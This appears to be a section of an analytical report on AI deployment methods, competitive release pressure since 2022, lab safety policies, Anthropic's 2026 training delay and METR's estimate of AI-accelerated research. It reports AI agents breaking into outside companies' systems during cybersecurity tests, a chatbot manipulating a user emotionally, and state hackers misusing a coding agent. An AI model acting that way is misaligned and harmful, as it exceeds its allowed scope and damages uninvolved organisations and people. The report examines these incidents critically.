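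Such partners are well placed to judge usefulness separately from capability. Imagine two models that search a company's code for security flaws. Model A reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real. Model B reports 150, of which 90 are real. Model A would score higher on a benchmark that counted real flaws. But if each report takes two hours to check and the security team has 300 hours, the team can check only 150 reports, and will confirm about 15 flaws with model A and 90 with model B. The company's engineers would also know which flaws are in software it still uses and which repairs would break something else.

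A programme like Glasswing can't reveal much about whether its model helps an accountant or a teacher. When a developer limits access because a model is dangerous, it has good reason to choose partners who can reduce the danger. To learn what makes the model useful more generally, it would need to choose people from a wide range of jobs and give them a version without the most dangerous functions.

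That need not require a huge number of people. Thirty participants in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would come to 1,320, about as many as took part in the Oxford trial. If the developer picked them at random, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the thirty in an occupation would encounter a problem that affects one person in ten, and a 45% chance for a problem that affects one in fifty. Random selection matters because organisations that volunteer for early access tend to be keen on AI and to have staff who can make it work. A village school with one overworked administrator is unlikely to apply, although a confusing tool might do the most harm there.

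Even 1,320 well-chosen people would miss rarer problems, and uses in jobs that nobody thought to include. They couldn't show what happens when every pupil in a school has the same assistant, unless the developer gave it to a whole school. Limited access also takes time, so a rival may launch first, and testers may reveal what the model can do. But if something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw the model from a few hundred organisations far more easily than from millions of users who have come to depend on it.

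### The methods compared

The table assumes that developers keep their results private unless it says otherwise.

| Method | What it can show about usefulness | People exposed to the model | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests built from people's jobs | Whether a professional or client would accept the finished work, and why not | Paid reviewers, who see only the output | Scores, if the developer or tester publishes them |
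| Evaluation designed around a workplace | What that organisation needs, and which questions only real use can answer | None during planning; some staff if a trial follows | Little |
| Panels such as FRAME's | How people use, overrule or abandon a system on realistic tasks | Thousands of participants, on substitute tasks | General results, since FRAME plans to publish some |
| Simulated users | Which of two versions is likely to be better, and some crude faults | None, if the developer isolates the system | Nothing |
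| Replay of past requests | How a new model handles what people asked an old one | None, though the method uses people's past conversations | Nothing |
| Internal use | Effects on daily work over months, for people like the staff | Staff, and outsiders if an agent can reach their systems | Little, unless staff talk or the company announces it |
| Limited access | Effects on selected outsiders' own work, including jobs the developer doesn't have | Partners and the people they serve | That the model exists, and some of its strengths |
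| General release | Rare problems, unplanned uses and effects across society | Anyone, including people who never chose the product | What the product does and how well it sells |

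## The record of competition and harm since 2022

A launch makes a race more dangerous if it makes rivals hurry and hurrying makes them less careful. There is good evidence since 2022 that launches make rivals hurry. The evidence that hurrying has reduced safety is more mixed, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests.

### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

Google had built a conversational model, LaMDA, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had let few outsiders use it. In December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and would move more conservatively, CNBC reported. But Google soon became less cautious. The New York Times reported the same month that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January, it reported that Google planned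 to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its ethical reviews of new products.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made [Google] dance".

That April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its public launch had found it alarming. One said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. According to Bloomberg, the head of the team that reviewed such risks overruled her own reviewers, who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added risks to the reviewers' list before passing it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The employees were describing tests, not accidents among users,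 and a company under no pressure might have made the same decision. But Google had held back for more than a year and then changed its approach within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT very probably made it hurry.

Microsoft first released its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list. A week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

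The example doesn't support this very strong form of the developers' claim. Microsoft said the model could become confused in conversations of 15 or more questions, and soon limited each conversation to five. An employee could have found the problem by holding a conversation that long. Perhaps nobody at Microsoft had expected people to chat with a search engine for so long, but a few dozen testers would probably have done so in an evening.

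OpenAI has since had to react to competitors, as Google did earlier. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That December, after Google launched Gemini 3, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had declared his own code red and put off other projects, including advertising, to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. Users probably benefited from that, so a company can hurry without becoming less safe.

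Leads have also shortened. GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its launch in March 2023. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone could download trailed the best models by about three months on average. According to Amodei, leading American developers are now seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies.

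Developers buy similar chips, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they might stay close together even if none of them sold anything. Short leads therefore don't prove that releases cause the hurry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, says OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A rival's launch can change when a company announces a finished model, and perhaps how many weeks it spends on final tests, but it has much less effect on work that began months before.

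### Less time for testing

Most safety testing happens in the final weeks before launch, so a small change in the launch date can matter a good deal. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o appeared. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

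In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. The company had spent about six months testing GPT-4, including the months when ChatGPT became famous, so ChatGPT's success did not immediately shorten OpenAI's tests.

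That reply has some merit, since a program can ask a model 10,000 questions overnight and a small update needs less testing than a new model. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Automation helps with tests that somebody has already thought of, but it can't replace two months of people trying things. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI gave testers less time, and that in at least one case it did so because of a rival. They are much weaker evidence that a more dangerous product reached the public as a result, because nobody knows what the missing weeks would have revealed.

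### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competition into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model. This may be true of the danger from a particular recipe, but it is less convincing for harms that grow with the number of dangerous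 models, because each company's failure can then hurt different people.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to delay development only if it thought both that the danger was significant and that it was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping alone.

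The two changes are evidence of different kinds of pressure. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a product, so it links one company's launch directly to another's safeguards. Anthropic's condition depends on who is ahead, and a rival could be ahead with a model it had never sold, so the condition has more to do with competition in developing AI than in releasing it.

Neither change shows that a company removed a safeguard from any particular model. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, its new policy also added regular public reports about risk, which let outsiders criticise its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the first of these reports, with access to some unpublished material, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

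### Models that companies held back

Competition does not always defeat caution. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 only days before, so OpenAI held back when it had most reason to respond with its own launch. OpenAI had released a later version of Astra by the end of November, so the decision delayed it by some weeks but did not stop it from competing.

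Anthropic announced several restrictions on 30 November, in an essay by Amodei. Some news reports merged them into a single six-week pause, but they cover different things:

| Restriction | What it covers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model, the first main stage of training | Models that Anthropic had already trained |
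| Hold on general release, with no fixed end | New frontier models, meaning the most capable ones | Models already on sale, and access for selected customers |
| Limit on internal use | One frontier model, while Anthropic tested it and strengthened its monitoring | Some use by staff |
| Wait of 14 days | Use of a newly trained frontier model to help make later models more capable | Work on safety and security |

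Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These programs look for signs that someone is using a model to do harm, and Anthropic had found that they were not yet good enough for more capable models.

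Anthropic also delayed the training to guard better against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

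A six-week delay is large compared with a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival and nothing else changed, the delay would erase almost half its lead. But a company can keep improving a model it has already trained, so starting the next one six weeks late may set it back by less than six weeks.

### Critics of the delay

The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the public never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough for the company to continue. The post makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait, because Anthropic draws the line between safety research and work on more capable models.

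There is some evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market listing filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The filing also suggests that the delay was not new on 30 November. Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. The filing doesn't rule that out, though in it Anthropic gave the theft of model weights as the reason for the delay.

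Anthropic's customers saw little sign of a slowdown. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before the second. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.2 that day, but only to approved organisations. An Anthropic executive told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors reward restraint, because a widely followed share index was adding the company at the close of trading and many funds had to buy the shares. But it does make it hard to argue that announcing a delay immediately lowers a company's share price.

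Google did not slow down in the same period. Freedom Bunker counts four releases in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and says Google claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also published a new model on 4 November. These releases show that Anthropic's restraint was not part of a general slowdown, although they all came before Amodei's essay and so were not attempts to exploit it. They fit the models by Fudenberg and Koh in which a firm's decision to stop helps only if rivals can see it and prefer to stop too.

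### Competition over safety

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, the companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

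In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By the end of November evaluators from METR and two other organisations were working at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

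Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A successful product can therefore lead rivals both to copy a safety practice and to build their next model faster. thezvi thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he finds even the safest company's precautions far too weak. The argument for the strategy also depends on whether rivals copy safety practices or products faster. Google answered ChatGPT with its own product in about two months, while the promise about evaluators came almost four years into the race.

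### Break-ins during tests

The incidents that made AI safety a major public concern in 2026 mostly did not involve customers. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, traced the attack to an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity abilities. KTVU lists similar disclosures by three other developers:

- Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations.
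- Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company after an outside tester set up an exercise wrongly.
- Google said that a model had broken into three companies in May, but disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it.

Keeping these models away from customers would not have prevented the break-ins, which happened before any release or independently of one. OpenAI's argument that use reveals faults missed by tests doesn't apply here, because the tests caused the damage. The organisations harmed had not agreed to take part.

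Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Testing on that scale, like replaying past requests, can reveal rare faults if somebody reads the records, but the developer also has to isolate the tests well enough that a fault can't hurt anyone.

Competition may still have contributed, since a company in a hurry may set up its tests badly or put off reading the results. None of these disclosures shows that this happened, and an unhurried company can also make mistakes. Even if hurry was to blame, it might have come from the race to develop better models rather than from pressure to sell them.

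Other harms do depend on release. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Anyone could buy Claude Code, and Anthropic would have had a better chance of keeping the attackers out if it had limited access to customers it had checked, although they might have used another company's model. Anthropic's hold on general release is aimed at this sort of misuse, but it does little about break-ins during tests.

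### Money from products

A release can also increase the danger inside a laboratory by funding the work done there. A successful product earns revenue and attracts investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 27 times what Sutskever's company had raised without selling a product. Investors were buying part of a business with millions of users, and a laboratory that had never released anything probably could not have raised as much.

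Anthropic said in its filing for the listing that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The warning shows that the company expects its investors to care about the conflict between safety and commercial success, but not that it will sacrifice safety, since companies have to list many possible risks in such a document. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned more generally that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute.

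Money is therefore the strongest link between release and the break-ins, though an indirect one. Without income from earlier products, the developers would probably have had weaker agents to test in 2026. But any successful product brings in income, including one released late and with great care. The link is therefore a reason to worry about how fast companies grow, and much less a reason to delay a launch by a few months.

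### Coding assistants and the pace of AI research

Improvements to coding assistants also help AI research, because AI researchers write software. If a customer reports that Claude Code keeps rewriting files she told it to leave alone, and Anthropic fixes the fault, both she and the Anthropic engineer building the next model work faster. Learning what makes an AI system useful to nurses would help a developer's own research much less.

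The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined results from unreleased models, data on computing power and records of how staff used AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR took no payment for the work but had free use of Anthropic's models.

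The estimate depends a good deal on how METR made the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main alternatives:

| Basis for the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with different choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
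| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, a rate that rose from 1 to 1.9 would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it calls the 80% figure very uncertain.

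Anthropic staff claimed a far larger effect in informal polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, which makes sense given how badly developers had judged their own speed in its 2025 trial. A large gain on some tasks can also produce a modest gain overall. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

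### What METR could not show

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic used its right to remove unpublished information from the report, cutting the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made them harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks.

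McCandlish's reason is fair, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should, although METR has shown it is willing to disagree with the company. In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It also found that the company's public report had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

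The measurement also has problems, several of which METR acknowledges, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

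METR was also measuring capability, not usefulness to customers. Tech Trenches is written by a daily user of coding agents who says he avoided the newest Claude model for most of the year because it followed instructions badly. He points out that a model can do better on well-specified benchmark tasks while doing worse on his codebase. He is one customer with an obvious grievance, but METR's figures can't show that he is wrong.

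### Would keeping coding assistants private slow research?

Most of the acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by thezvi, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The faster pace is clear only when the internal models are included.

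A developer could therefore keep a coding assistant from every customer and still use it to speed up its own research. It might do more research that way, because it would not use computing power to serve customers. But it would lose revenue and customer complaints. Complaints about Claude Code have presumably made Anthropic's internal models better at research too, but METR did not estimate how much.

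The 14-day wait is meant to slow this process directly. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a two-week wait would leave its researchers using the previous model about a third of the time. If each new model makes research 10% faster, the wait would slow research by about 3%. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. At 90 days, researchers would always be at least two models behind, and on the same assumptions they would work at least 17% more slowly. Neither rule would stop a developer from selling a new model to customers on the day it was ready.
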